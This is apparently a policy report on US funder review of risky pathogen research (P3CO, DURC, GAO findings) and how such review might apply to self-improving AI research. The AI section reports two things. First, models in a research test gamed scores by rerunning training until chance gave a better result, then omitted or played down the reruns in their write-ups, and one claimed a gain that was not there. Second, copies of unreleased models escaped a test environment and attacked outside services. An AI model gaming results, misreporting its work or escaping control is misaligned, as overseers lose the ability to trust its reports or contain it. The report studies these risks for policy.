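# Funder Review Rules for Publicly Financed Research on Recursively Self-Improving AI

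## Grant-stage review and self-improving AI

Grant-stage review is an assessment of a research project's dangers that a funder carries out or requires before it releases the money. The best-known case comes from virology. From 2017, the US government required an extra review before it funded a small class of pathogen experiments, because a virus altered to spread more easily could escape and kill people who had nothing to do with the research. Public agencies also fund artificial intelligence research, some of which now aims at AI systems that improve AI systems. Whether a similar review would work there depends first on what a funder can see and control during an award.

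### How a funder makes an award

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) is the main federal funder of medical research, and *High Risk Research* (2026), a report from GAO, the audit office of Congress, describes how it awards grants. An HHS agency such as the National Institutes of Health (NIH) publishes a solicitation announcing the funding and the criteria for receiving it. Researchers apply, usually through a university. In a step called merit review or peer review, experts from inside or outside the government judge each application on its scientific and technical merit, including whether the work is worth doing and whether the applicants can do it. Agency officials then make the final choice and send the winners a notice of award, which sets the sum, the period, and the terms and conditions.

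Before the notice goes out, the agency also conducts a "pre-award risk review". Under the general federal grant rules, this mostly covers risks posed by the applicant, such as shaky finances, poor bookkeeping, or a bad record on earlier awards. The dangers of the experiment itself are reviewed separately. According to GAO, NIH asks its peer reviewers to point out biohazards, and once a panel has recommended a proposal, NIH staff go through a checklist of safety problems, including whether the work involves "select agents", the pathogens and toxins whose possession and use federal law restricts. NIH can refuse funding if it thinks the risks can't be reduced enough.

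Once the work starts, the funder's control over it comes from the award conditions, the duties a recipient accepts with the money. Most federal research grants require a progress report at least once a year, and NIH reviews that report before releasing the next year's funding. A recipient who breaks a condition risks losing payments or the whole award. The weakness is that the researchers write the report themselves, after the experiments.

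The funder's control over the research also depends on the legal form of the award. A grant supports work that the researcher has proposed, and federal law reserves it for projects in which the agency does not expect to be substantially involved. If the agency does expect to be, it uses a cooperative agreement. Under a contract, the agency is buying something, so it specifies what it wants, can inspect and reject the work, and can usually order changes or end the contract at its own convenience. Most federal purchasing rules do not apply to "other transaction" agreements, so the funder's control depends on what it negotiates. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response, the HHS office that buys medicines and vaccines for emergencies, uses both contracts and other transactions. GAO reports that the same technical panel there considers whether a proposed experiment could make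 a pathogen more transmissible or virulent and whether it is likely to move a vaccine or treatment closer to approval. Any of these types of award could require researchers to stop and report when they reach some limit, but contract officers have more practice than grants officers in enforcing such a requirement.

### What the pathogen terms mean

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger trait by altering its genes. Most of it raises no concern. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), in *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*, note that the term ordinarily covers standard laboratory techniques that virologists have used for decades, but has since become a catch-all that also includes much riskier work. In 2016 a federal advisory board tried to separate the two with the phrase "gain-of-function research of concern", meaning the few experiments that could produce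 a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. GAO uses the same phrase more broadly, for any research that adds, removes or strengthens a trait in a microbe in a way that could raise the risk of human illness or death. The difference matters because the definition used in a grant-stage review determines which proposals get extra scrutiny.

US policy has mostly relied on two narrower terms. An enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, or ePPP, is a pathogen that researchers have made more transmissible or more virulent and that is likely to spread widely among people and cause serious illness or death. Dual use research of concern, or DURC, is life-science research whose results someone could directly misapply to do serious harm. The hazard in DURC can be a published method alone, rather than an organism as with an ePPP. In 2001, for example, researchers made a strain of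 mousepox that could defeat vaccines and existing immunity. Mousepox does not infect people, but the work raised fears that someone would try the same modification on smallpox, which does.

Experts disagree about how much good gain-of-function research of concern has done. Seven of the eight experts GAO interviewed said it had advanced knowledge of pathogens, but the eight split evenly on whether it had helped to produce vaccines and treatments. Seven agreed that it carries risks of accident or misuse. None of the literature GAO reviewed identified an outbreak, or even a single illness, that had definitely come from such work, though one of the experts held that COVID-19 had done so "beyond a reasonable doubt". Reviewers of pathogen proposals have therefore had to weigh disputed benefits against the risk of an accident, with no confirmed case to guide them.

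### From the bird flu papers to the 2026 policy

The US rules grew out of two experiments on H5N1 bird flu. Two teams, both with NIH money, modified the virus until it could pass through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble ours. The controversy broke out in late 2011, when the manuscripts were already with the journals. By then the funder had nothing left to decide except whether to object to publication. The main steps since are these:

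- 2012: The journals published both papers, and the government issued its first DURC policy, which told agencies to look for such research among the projects they fund.
- 2014: A companion policy gave universities and laboratories review duties of their own. In the autumn the government paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful.
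- 2017: The White House published guidance on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight, known as P3CO, which recommended a department-level review of ePPP proposals before funding. HHS adopted a framework for doing this in December, and the pause ended.
- 2024: The White House merged the DURC and ePPP rules into one policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025.
- 2025: In May President Trump rescinded the merged policy by executive order and called for a stricter one. NIH suspended funding for the projects concerned in June.
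- 2026: The replacement, issued in July, bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and sends possible cases to a single outside review body.

The merged policy of 2024 never took effect. In October 2024, Gillum and colleagues brought together 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and scientists in Reno for two days to review it. The participants liked its aims but found the text close to unusable, because key terms were undefined and there was little federal guidance on what a risk plan or an inspection would involve. They worried that two institutions would interpret the same rule in opposite ways. They also raised a problem that redrafting would not fix, which was that the policy, like its predecessors, worked through federal funding, so research could move to places outside the reach of that funding and its rules.

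### How far AI does AI research

Recursively self-improving AI is AI that does a substantial part of the work of making itself or its successors more capable, so that each gain helps to produce the next. The definition depends heavily on what counts as "substantial", so it is easier to think of self-improvement as a matter of degree.

At the low end, AI tools speed up the work of human researchers, who still decide what to try. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, reports that most of the people he meets at the leading laboratories now write code entirely through AI systems, and increasingly have those systems write the tests and check the code too. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) counts this as automating a major component of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes staff pasting short snippets from chatbots into their text editors in 2023 to 2025,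 and agents writing whole files in 2025 and 2026.

More advanced agents run whole experiments. A person sets a goal and supplies computing power, and the agent proposes ideas, tests them and keeps what works, sometimes for days. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 such runs, in which 18 models tried to find a better optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training, for a small language model. Each run used eight high-end chips and lasted up to eight days. Prime Intellect is unsure that methods found this way would carry over to real model training. At Anthropic, nine agents worked in parallel on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one, a problem in AI safety. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, says in a 2026 report that Anthropic's models achieved a 97% performance improvement on an open safety problem,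 against 23% for two human researchers with a similar amount of time. Both projects gave the agents a numerical score to improve, which much research lacks.

No laboratory has reported the most advanced case, a system that designs its successors with little human direction. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* quotes Clark, who in October 2025 described the current state as "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy". Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have given 2028 as the date for full automation of AI research, according to IFP, and a simple forecasting model from the evaluation group METR projects that more than 99% of the tasks will be automated by 2032. IFP divides the work into software engineering, where progress is fast and fairly well measured, and "research taste", the judgement about which experiments are worth running,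 where the evidence is thinner.

The research group Epoch AI tested that second ability directly in October 2026. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which two models had to invent a training method as good as one from a recent human paper that neither had seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each AI got 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. On a generous reading, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But its method slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% when the comparison used similar running times and excluded the parts that broke the spirit of the task. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older techniques. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 produced a technique that did not improve performance, although the model reported an improvement. Two newer models, whose training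 data probably included the paper, scored better but still did not fully solve the task.

This evidence covers one task and a handful of models, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models do far better than those of a year earlier. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026), also says in its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". For a funder, though, the more troubling result may be how the agents wrote up their work. Both models reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the result. Sol's write-up omitted the reruns, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. A funder that relies on yearly progress reports would have to worry about whether a person or an AI had drafted them.

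Google DeepMind has made two statements that are hard to reconcile. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report released with that model in October, lists "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" as a headline finding. It adds that some components of the work are becoming automated but humans remain involved. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that on 29 November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. Google had released four Gemini 4 models in the five weeks to 18 November.

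The conflict is probably partly about words. The question in the October report is whether the whole process, from idea to finished model, has become significantly faster. Kavukcuoglu seems to have meant something looser, AI that helps scientists design, train and debug the next model. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that the DeepMind chief did not claim the loop runs on its own. The figures in the October report are consistent with either account. AI writes over 75% of the laboratory's production code, but about 88% of code changes still need repeated human guidance or contributions. The situation may also have changed between October and late November, or a chief executive's remarks to a newspaper may be less careful than a safety report. Either way, if a funder's rules used "recursive self-improvement" in Kavukcuoglu's sense, they would cover nearly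 every AI group whose members use a coding assistant, while rules using the strictest sense would not yet cover any group.

### What merit review leaves out

IFP gives two reasons for funders to review such projects separately. Faster AI research could bring dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons sooner, leaving less time to build defences. It could also reduce human oversight of how new models are developed. IFP acknowledges that the existing evidence makes these risks hard to evaluate. However, AI research already has a documented accident, which gain-of-function work lacks on GAO's evidence. In July 2026, several copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face. A check at public release would have come too late to prevent this.

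Merit review is poorly suited to handling the risks of self-improving AI because it rewards the capability gains that cause the concern. If a proposal describes an agent that finds better training methods, a panel is likely to score it higher the larger the expected gain in capability. The ordinary criteria don't require the panel to consider what happens if the project works too well. A risk review could cover that question and lead the funder to reject the proposal, or to fund it on condition that the agent runs without internet access and that the team stops and reports if the agent's performance passes a set level.

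What could a funder's review do about self-improving AI that merit review does not, and how much of the research would it cover? The second question is awkward because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the companies behind nearly all of the evidence above, do not need grants to continue their work. The biosafety officers in Reno feared that research would move away from federal funding, but most frontier AI work was never federally funded.

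## The four projects reviewed under the 2017 pathogen framework

The HHS review grew out of a narrower rule for bird flu. In February 2013, HHS began requiring department-level review of proposals for research that could make H5N1 spread through the air between mammals. That August it added H7N9, another bird flu, which had begun killing people in China. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, treats the 2013 rule as the model for all the later ones. Each has a trigger that decides which proposals need extra review, principles the research must satisfy, and a review above the level of the funding agency. Epstein, now at the RAND Corporation, used to work on biosecurity at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), so this is partly an insider's account.

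OSTP extended the approach to all ePPP research in January 2017. Its *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms* (2017) did not bind agencies, but an agency had to adopt a matching review before it could lift its part of the 2014 funding pause. HHS adopted one in December, and NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) followed the same month. According to Epstein, no other department issued an equivalent policy, so the pause stayed in force for the rest of the government. The HHS reviews are therefore the only record of how P3CO worked.

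### Which proposals needed review

Under HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017), an agency had to refer for review any proposal it was considering funding that was "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use" an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen (ePPP). The resulting pathogen had to be likely both to spread widely among people and to make them seriously ill, but the starting organism did not. Epstein notes that many people misread the term as meaning a pandemic pathogen that someone has made worse, when an animal virus that had never infected humans could also qualify if the changes made it transmissible and virulent enough.

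The earlier triggers, in the 2013 rule and the 2014 pause, had named particular viruses. In 2016 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts that advises the government, proposed that the trigger should depend on what the research was likely to produce. Such a trigger can cover a pathogen that nobody thought to list, but it requires someone to predict the result of an experiment. Some researchers objected that if they could predict the result, they wouldn't need the experiment. Epstein's answer is that any rule meant to stop a dangerous project in advance has to rely on prediction, so the only choice is whether the prediction is reasonable. A funder would have the same trouble with a proposal for an AI agent that looks for better training methods, because the size of the improvement is what the researchers are trying to find out.

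HHS excluded three kinds of work:

- natural pathogens that are circulating in or recovered from nature, however great their pandemic potential;
- surveillance, including taking samples and sequencing them;
- developing and producing vaccines, which can involve making strains that grow quickly.

The last two exclusions were broader than NSABB had intended. In 2016 the board gave surveillance and vaccine work as examples of research that would generally not need extra review, but said that any study producing a pathogen with both dangerous properties should get it. OSTP turned the examples into outright exemptions, and HHS copied them. As a result, a vaccine project could in principle make a virus with both properties without anyone having to refer the project for review.

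### From the programme officer to the award

A proposal first had to pass ordinary peer review. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH most involved with potential pandemic pathogens, nearly always handled the next steps. According to GAO's 2023 audit of the framework, *Public Health Preparedness*, a NIAID programme officer, who managed grants, picked out proposals that might fall under the framework. A committee within the institute then decided whether to refer them to HHS.

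According to GAO's 2026 report, the committee also told researchers that they could go ahead with the departmental review, change or remove the work that required it, or submit a new proposal. A researcher could therefore avoid the review by dropping an experiment, and the HHS list of reviewed projects would not show this. The screen may have stopped or altered more research than the list suggests, but there is no public figure for how much.

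A separate committee already screened research in NIH's own laboratories for dual-use concerns, but NIH did not formally require the committee to look for ePPPs until September 2022, almost five years after the framework began.

A referral included a risk-benefit analysis of the project and a plan for reducing the risks. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR) then convened the departmental review group. HHS wanted the group to cover science, biosafety, biosecurity, medical countermeasures, law, ethics, several areas of public health and defence, and the funding agency's views. The reviewers were to take extra care with proposals likely to help a pathogen defeat immunity, resist treatment, evade detection or infect new hosts. They could find the research acceptable, unacceptable, or acceptable if the researchers changed certain experiments or added safeguards.

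Sources disagree about whether this advice was binding. GAO calls it non-binding. HHS officials told the auditors that the National Security Council had settled the matter while OSTP was drafting its guidance, and that only the funding agency could award money or attach conditions to it. But Epstein writes that a proposal could not be funded once the departmental review had rejected it. The OSTP guidance partly supports both readings. It directs agencies to consider funding only projects that satisfy its principles, but also states that it is not binding. The question never arose in practice because NIAID did not fund any ePPP work that the group had advised against.

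The funding agency made the final decision and reported it to HHS and OSTP. If it chose to fund the project, it wrote the safeguards into the award and had to make sure the researchers followed them. HHS suggested conditions such as redesigned experiments, stronger containment, a check on whether existing drugs and vaccines would work against the new pathogen, and a plan for communicating the results. ASPR officials told GAO that they could require an agency to notify them if approved research had an unexpected outcome.

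### The eight criteria

The departmental group judged each proposal against eight criteria, which in shortened form were:

1. Independent experts have found the research scientifically sound.
2. The pathogen is a credible source of a future human pandemic.
3. The potential benefits to society justify the potential risks.
4. No feasible alternative would answer the same question equally well at lower risk.
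5. The researcher and the institution have shown that they can do the work safely and securely, and can respond quickly to accidents and security breaches.
6. The researchers can be expected to communicate their results responsibly.
7. The type of funding allows the government and the institution to manage the risks and oversee the work from start to finish.
8. The research is ethically justifiable.

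HHS would pay someone to make a pathogen only if it was a plausible cause of a pandemic. Epstein calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle and considers it the most important of the original 2013 criteria. If a pathogen would almost certainly never arise outside the laboratory, studying it protects nobody, and it could cause an outbreak only by escaping from the research. The principle also limits what people can claim under the third criterion. The "potential" benefits in that criterion need not be specific or likely, so Epstein worries that hoped-for knowledge could be used to justify almost any risk.

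Epstein also suspects that HHS loosened OSTP's rules when it copied them. OSTP had written that projects should satisfy every principle, while HHS said that its reviewers would "consider" the criteria together with other relevant factors, which seems to allow a strength in one area to make up for a weakness in another. But the HHS framework ends by stating that the review group will recommend against funding research that does not meet all of the criteria. Outsiders can't tell which reading the reviewers followed, because HHS has not published how they applied the criteria to any proposal.

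### What happened to the four projects

ASPR's *Research Reviews*, the current HHS page on the subject, lists four projects. Two were influenza studies that had passed peer review in 2013. One was called "Transmissibility of Avian Influenza Viruses in Mammals", and the other dealt with airborne transmission of H7N9. Both were already funded when the government announced its pause in October 2014, and the researchers had to spend the money on other work within the same awards.

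NIH referred both projects to HHS in 2018. The review group found them acceptable with changes intended to increase the benefits and reduce the risks, and concluded that no safer method would answer the same questions equally well. NIAID wrote the changes into the awards and released the money in 2019, more than four years after the pause began. GAO checked the two awards and found that their terms matched the group's recommendations, including extra reporting requirements. NIAID's support for the mammal study ended in August 2020, and its support for the H7N9 project has since ended.

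HHS did not announce these approvals. *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, a commentary from early 2020, criticizes the department for approving the experiments without notifying the public or describing how it reached its decision.

The project referred in 2019 belonged to the Centers of Excellence for Influenza Research and Surveillance, and only part of it involved ePPPs. Official accounts of what the reviewers decided do not agree. An earlier version of the HHS page, from when there had been only three reviews, differs from the current one, and GAO has described the case in two ways:

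| Account | The review group's finding | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| HHS, earlier page | Some of the ePPP research was acceptable with extra safeguards | NIAID redirected all the money to approaches without ePPPs |
| GAO, 2023 | The proposal was acceptable with extra safeguards | NIH funded it after a revision removed the ePPP research |
| ASPR, current page | The ePPP parts were "not acceptable for HHS funding as proposed" | NIAID recommended removing them, and NIH funded the rest |
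| GAO, 2026 | No separate finding for this project | Three of the four projects "were modified or had elements removed" to make them acceptable |

These accounts can both be true. Research that is acceptable only with extra safeguards is not acceptable as proposed. According to the earlier page, only a subset of the ePPP work was acceptable, so the group may also have rejected the rest. But in the earlier version, the reviewers were willing to let some of the research go ahead and NIAID decided against it, while in the current one the reviewers appear to have turned it down themselves.

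The current page also describes the two 2018 projects as "acceptable" with recommended changes, although they too needed changes before they could go ahead. The new wording for the 2019 project was in place by the time HHS had added a fourth project to the page, and HHS now describes the findings on both of those projects in one sentence. HHS may have merged two different outcomes to save space. The earlier account is probably more reliable, since HHS wrote it closer to the event and GAO's 2023 audit supports it.

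NIAID referred the last project in 2024. It "consisted mainly of ePPP work", according to an intermediate version of ASPR's page *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*. In the clearest refusal under the framework, the group found the ePPP parts unacceptable as proposed, and NIAID funded none of the project. HHS does not release information about proposals it hasn't funded, so the public does not know which pathogen was involved, who wanted to study it, or why the reviewers objected. Other researchers therefore cannot tell from this case what HHS would refuse in the future.

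### The 21 projects caught by the 2014 pause

The 2014 pause affected far more projects than the four reviewed under the 2017 framework. NIH initially identified 18 projects, according to a U.S. Government question-and-answer sheet from the time, and GAO reports that the total later reached 21.

Some of the paused projects resumed before the new framework existed. The pause allowed the head of a funding agency to exempt research that was "urgently necessary to protect public health or national security", according to NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects*. Francis Collins, then the director of NIH, told The New York Times that 10 of the 21 projects, all on influenza or MERS, had received exceptions (Newser, *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*). When OSTP issued its guidance in 2017, ASPR said that HHS projects with paused funding would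 go through the new review, but only two of the remaining 11 did. The other nine are not on the HHS list of reviews.

The pause and the framework had different triggers, so NIH did not necessarily hide nine projects from the reviewers. The U.S. Government statement that began the pause covered research likely to make a pathogen either more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. Under the 2017 framework, the resulting pathogen had to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. Many paused projects could have met the first test and failed the second. Others may have ended during the three-year pause, or their researchers may have given up the experiments in question.

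Epstein says that the people who wrote the policy were quite surprised to see only four reviews in seven years. He compares this with a survey by Gillum and colleagues, in which 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said that their institutions did research that might generate ePPPs. Several of the 63 may have worked at the same place, but Epstein still thinks the answers point to many tens of institutions. He argues that either the respondents had a much broader idea of an ePPP than the official definition, or the policy was missing most of the research it was meant to cover, and he finds neither explanation reassuring.

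The survey did not examine any projects, so it can't show which is right. But it suggests that the people responsible for spotting this research inside universities understood the term differently from the government. The best-known dispute over a referral, about a grant for bat coronavirus research, also depended on what the definition covered.

### GAO's test of the framework

GAO compared the framework with five elements of effective oversight that it had previously used to assess nuclear safety, oil and gas management, and high-containment laboratories, all areas where an unlikely accident could do enormous harm. Under these elements, an overseer should be able to perform reviews, be transparent, have enough technical expertise, be independent of those it oversees, and have the authority to enforce its requirements. GAO examined HHS policies and the two funded awards, and spoke to officials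 and ten outside experts. It found shortcomings in the ability to perform reviews and in transparency.

The departmental group could review only the proposals that funding agencies sent it, and HHS had never explained what "reasonably anticipated" meant. One expert told GAO that some people might take the phrase to mean that an ePPP was more likely than not, while others might think the result had to be certain. The framework referred readers to examples in NSABB's 2016 report, but GAO found that these mostly repeated the definition. Without a common standard, two agencies could treat the same proposal differently, and HHS had no way of knowing which proposals it should have received but didn't.

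NIH officials disagreed, telling GAO that the criteria for referral were well defined and adequate. Officials from HHS and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), however, accepted that the wording left room for subjective interpretation and said that more clarity would help. GAO also pointed out that NIAID had written its own guidance on when to refer a proposal, telling staff to err on the side of inclusion. The disagreement among officials within one department is better evidence that the rule was unclear than NIAID's guidance is, since agencies write instructions for clear rules too.

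GAO objected that HHS did not disclose who sat on the review group or how the group applied the eight criteria. Without this information, the auditors could not judge whether the reviewers had enough technical expertise. NIH, by contrast, publishes the selection criteria for its ordinary peer reviewers and detailed rules for how they score applications.

HHS gave several reasons for the secrecy. The group's chair said it protected the members' privacy and the integrity of the process, and officials told GAO that staff had received threats because people thought they were involved in gain-of-function research. HHS also did not want to expose researchers' intellectual property, and NIH said reviewers needed confidentiality to criticise proposals frankly. GAO asked for the members' names several times and never received them, according to *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive,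 advisers say*, an article by U.S. Right to Know, an advocacy group critical of this research. The chair eventually gave some of the names to a congressional committee in confidence.

The threats are a good reason to withhold names, but they don't explain why HHS could not describe the members' qualifications or the group's general method. HHS did tell GAO a little about both. The members were HHS officials, at least one came from the programme that regulates select agents, and the group judged whether an institution could work safely partly by its past record. GAO recommended that HHS publish this kind of information.

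GAO found no shortcoming in independence or enforcement. Separate internal committees screened proposals, and NIAID had put the group's recommendations into the two awards. But the departmental review was more independent than the initial screening. OSTP had encouraged agencies to reduce conflicts of interest by placing the review in an office that did not report to the head of the unit proposing to fund the research. The departmental group followed that advice because it was outside NIAID, but a committee within NIAID decided which proposals the group saw. By September 2022, every referral had come from NIAID.

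### Calls to widen the review

NSABB examined the framework at about the same time, after the government asked it in February 2022 to evaluate federal policies on both ePPP and dual-use research (NSABB, 2023). In preliminary findings that October, NSABB (2022) called for clearer instructions on what researchers and their institutions had to do to identify ePPP work. It also wanted stronger and better-funded local compliance, and a federal office to help institutions and check whether they were evaluating research properly.

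NSABB's later draft went further, according to U.S. Right to Know, and proposed that the definition include any engineered virus that could overwhelm the health care system, even one that was fairly mild in most people but spread extremely fast. The board also asked for more transparency, stricter checks on whether safer methods could answer the same question, and US rules for foreign laboratories doing high-risk work with US money. PharmaNewsIntel reports that it also recommended removing the blanket exclusions for surveillance and vaccine development.

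Virologists objected most strongly to that last change. In *Oversight of Pathogen Research Must Be Carefully Calibrated and Clearly Defined*, Lowen, Casadevall, Alwine and colleagues (2023) call surveillance and vaccine research society's main defences against pandemic pathogens. They ask whether scientists could have tracked SARS-CoV-2 and developed vaccines so quickly in the first year of the pandemic if NSABB's proposed rules had applied. They argue that even an expedited review would cause delays, and that surveillance is of little use to public health if it comes after the outbreak. They are also concerned about the seasonal flu vaccine, which manufacturers have to update every year. At the very least, they want the government to define exactly which surveillance and vaccine activities would need extra oversight.

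The four reviews provide little evidence about whether these delays would have been serious. The two projects from 2013 waited more than four years, but for most of that time HHS had no framework for reviewing them. Once NIH made the referrals in 2018, the money was available the following year. A year would be tolerable for a long-term study of transmission but far too long for a vaccine during an outbreak. The virologists and GAO both complained that the rules were vague, though the virologists mainly feared that unclear rules would cover too much research, while GAO feared that they would cover too little.

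As in 2016, NSABB also wanted oversight to cover privately funded research. OSTP had promised to consider this after its first evaluation of the 2017 guidance, but when GAO carried out its audit, HHS still had no oversight of privately funded ePPP research unless it involved a select agent. OSTP officials said they had focused on federally funded work because they understood that most of this research was federally funded. Neither they nor the National Security Council could tell GAO how much was privately funded. In April 2021, an official at one institution voluntarily told CDC about planned research there that could enhance SARS-CoV-2. CDC later added certain hybrids of the SARS and COVID-19 viruses to the select agent list. OSTP's assumption that most of the research is federally funded would not hold for self-improving AI.

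GAO made three recommendations to HHS in 2023. HHS agreed with the one about emergency exemptions from the select agent rules, and GAO's tracking page for *Public Health Preparedness* lists it as implemented. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed with the other two, which were to define "reasonably anticipated" and to publish more about the review group and its methods. GAO reports that both were still open in December 2025. Eight years after adopting the framework, HHS had still not told its agencies how likely an ePPP had to be before they should refer a proposal. Also still open was a 2009 proposal for a single federal body to evaluate high-containment laboratories nationwide, including private ones.

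## Dual-use review inside universities

HHS reviewers saw only the ePPP proposals that a committee inside the funding institute chose to send them. The policies on dual use research of concern (DURC) instead start the screening with the scientist who plans the experiment and a committee at the same university. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) set out instructions for federal agencies. The *United States Government Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use* (2014), which took effect a year later, did so for universities, companies and other institutions.

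### What counts as DURC

Both policies have a two-part trigger. The research must involve at least one of 15 listed agents and toxins, and it must produce, aim to produce, or be "reasonably anticipated to produce" at least one of seven effects. The list covers the viruses that cause Ebola, Marburg disease, smallpox (two strains), foot-and-mouth disease and rinderpest, along with highly pathogenic bird flu and the reconstructed 1918 flu virus. It also has the bacteria behind anthrax, plague, tularemia, glanders and melioidosis, as well as botulinum toxin and the bacteria that make it. The seven effects are:

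- making the agent more harmful;
- defeating immunity or a vaccine without a medical or agricultural reason;
- helping the agent resist treatment or escape detection;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making a population more susceptible to it;
- recreating a listed agent that has died out.

When work meets both parts, reviewers must still decide whether it is DURC, meaning that someone could directly misapply the results to pose a serious threat to health, agriculture, the environment or national security. Patterson (2012), in *Dual Use Research of Concern*, a presentation to the NIH director's advisers, called this decision "more of a judgment call" than the reviews universities already ran for animal, human-subject and recombinant DNA research. Patterson, then NIH's associate director for science policy, added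 that biologists do not normally learn in their training how others might misuse their work. Stony Brook University tells staff in a training script to expect very few projects to meet the full definition.

### From the researcher to the funder

The principal investigator, the scientist in charge of a project, must notify the university's institutional review entity as soon as the work involves a listed agent. The notice includes the investigator's assessment of whether any of the seven effects is likely. Under the 2013 draft, only the review entity would have assessed the effects. According to OSTP's *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014), nine of the 14 comments on this point supported having the investigator assess them too. Two institutions that already worked this way said it improved compliance and showed them who needed training. Four comments opposed the change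 on the grounds that the judgement was subjective and investigators lacked the expertise. Under the final policy, the investigator assesses the effects first and the review entity makes the final decision.

The committee needs at least five members, with enough breadth of expertise to judge the institution's research and some knowledge of biosafety, biosecurity and federal policy. Members must recuse themselves from reviewing projects they work on or have a direct financial interest in. A university can use its existing biosafety committee, or one run by a neighbouring institution or a company. The policy does not require outside members, so everyone on the committee may work for the university applying for the grant.

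If the committee finds both a listed agent and a listed effect, the university must tell the funder within 30 days, even if it decides that the project is not DURC. The funder can therefore see some of the cases that the university cleared, whereas HHS could not see the proposals that agencies decided not to refer under P3CO. But the funder gets no notice if the committee finds no listed effect.

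For a DURC project, the university has 90 days to send the funder a draft risk mitigation plan. The funder should respond within 30 days and finalize the plan within 60. The work should not go ahead until the funder has approved the plan, so a DURC finding could delay an experiment by about five months. After approval, the committee has to review the plan at least once a year.

A plan can use much the same safeguards that HHS suggested for ePPP awards, such as redesigned experiments and stronger containment. If these are not enough, the U.S. Government policy of 2012 lets an agency ask for voluntary cuts to the publication, classify the research, or refuse or end funding. Agreeing on cuts after the work was done had proved hard with the bird flu papers. As Patterson recounts, NSABB advised the authors in November 2011 to leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments.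 Four months later, it reviewed revised manuscripts and voted unanimously to support publishing one in full, and 12 to 6 to support publishing the data, methods and conclusions of the other.

Agencies also check projects with listed agents themselves, before deciding on funding and again when progress reports arrive. They can disagree with a university's finding in either direction. The university only has to finish its review before the research begins. The 2013 draft would have had universities review proposals before submitting them, but OSTP dropped the idea after eight of 13 comments pointed out that many proposals never win funding, so much of this effort would be wasted.

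GAO describes a different order in its 2026 report, in which the university's committee approves the research before the agency reviews it. NIH officials told GAO that they would not fund a proposal without the committee's approval. The difference may be because GAO was describing biosafety committees and DURC committees together. Under the 2014 policy, only the funder's own check has to happen before the award.

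The policy also covers research that the government does not fund, if it involves a listed agent and takes place at a US institution that receives federal money for life-science research. The university reports such research to NIH, which refers it to a suitable agency. A university that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for its other life-science research too. An institution that receives no federal life-science money is exempt, although the U.S. Government encourages it to set up its own review. A similar rule for AI would cover a university's industry-funded projects but not a company that takes no grants.

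### How many projects the policies covered

The 2012 policy asks agencies to report twice a year to the president's homeland security adviser. They count the projects that involve a listed agent, those also expected to have a listed effect, and those that meet the full definition of DURC. They also summarise the risks and the measures taken against them.

Little information about these reviews is public. NIH officials told GAO that the agency supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the listed agents from December 2017 to June 2024. That figure covers only the first part of the trigger. GAO does not say how many of the projects were DURC, and HHS agencies do not publish the number. Officials at ASPR and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said that, as of December 2024, they had funded no DURC or ePPP research, so any DURC projects within HHS must have belonged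 to NIH or CDC. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* had already called the public evidence on such reviews "fragmentary and partial" and argued that this makes it hard to learn from experience.

NIH's figure allows a rough comparison with the four projects that HHS reviewed under P3CO. At 200 to 300 projects a year, the total over six and a half years would be 1,300 to 1,950, and four is about 0.2 to 0.3% of that. This percentage is probably too low. NIH officials warned GAO that the yearly figures are not cumulative because projects run for several years, so adding them up counts many projects more than once. In the extreme case, where the same 200 to 300 projects ran throughout, four would be 1.3 to 2%.

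The two categories only partly overlap, so neither percentage is the share of listed-agent projects that involved an ePPP. Many listed agents are unlikely to cause a human pandemic. Anthrax, for instance, does not normally spread between people, and rinderpest was a disease of cattle. A researcher could also make an ePPP from an unlisted virus. The comparison shows only that departmental review was very rare relative to the amount of work with listed agents.

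### Lists and definitions by effect

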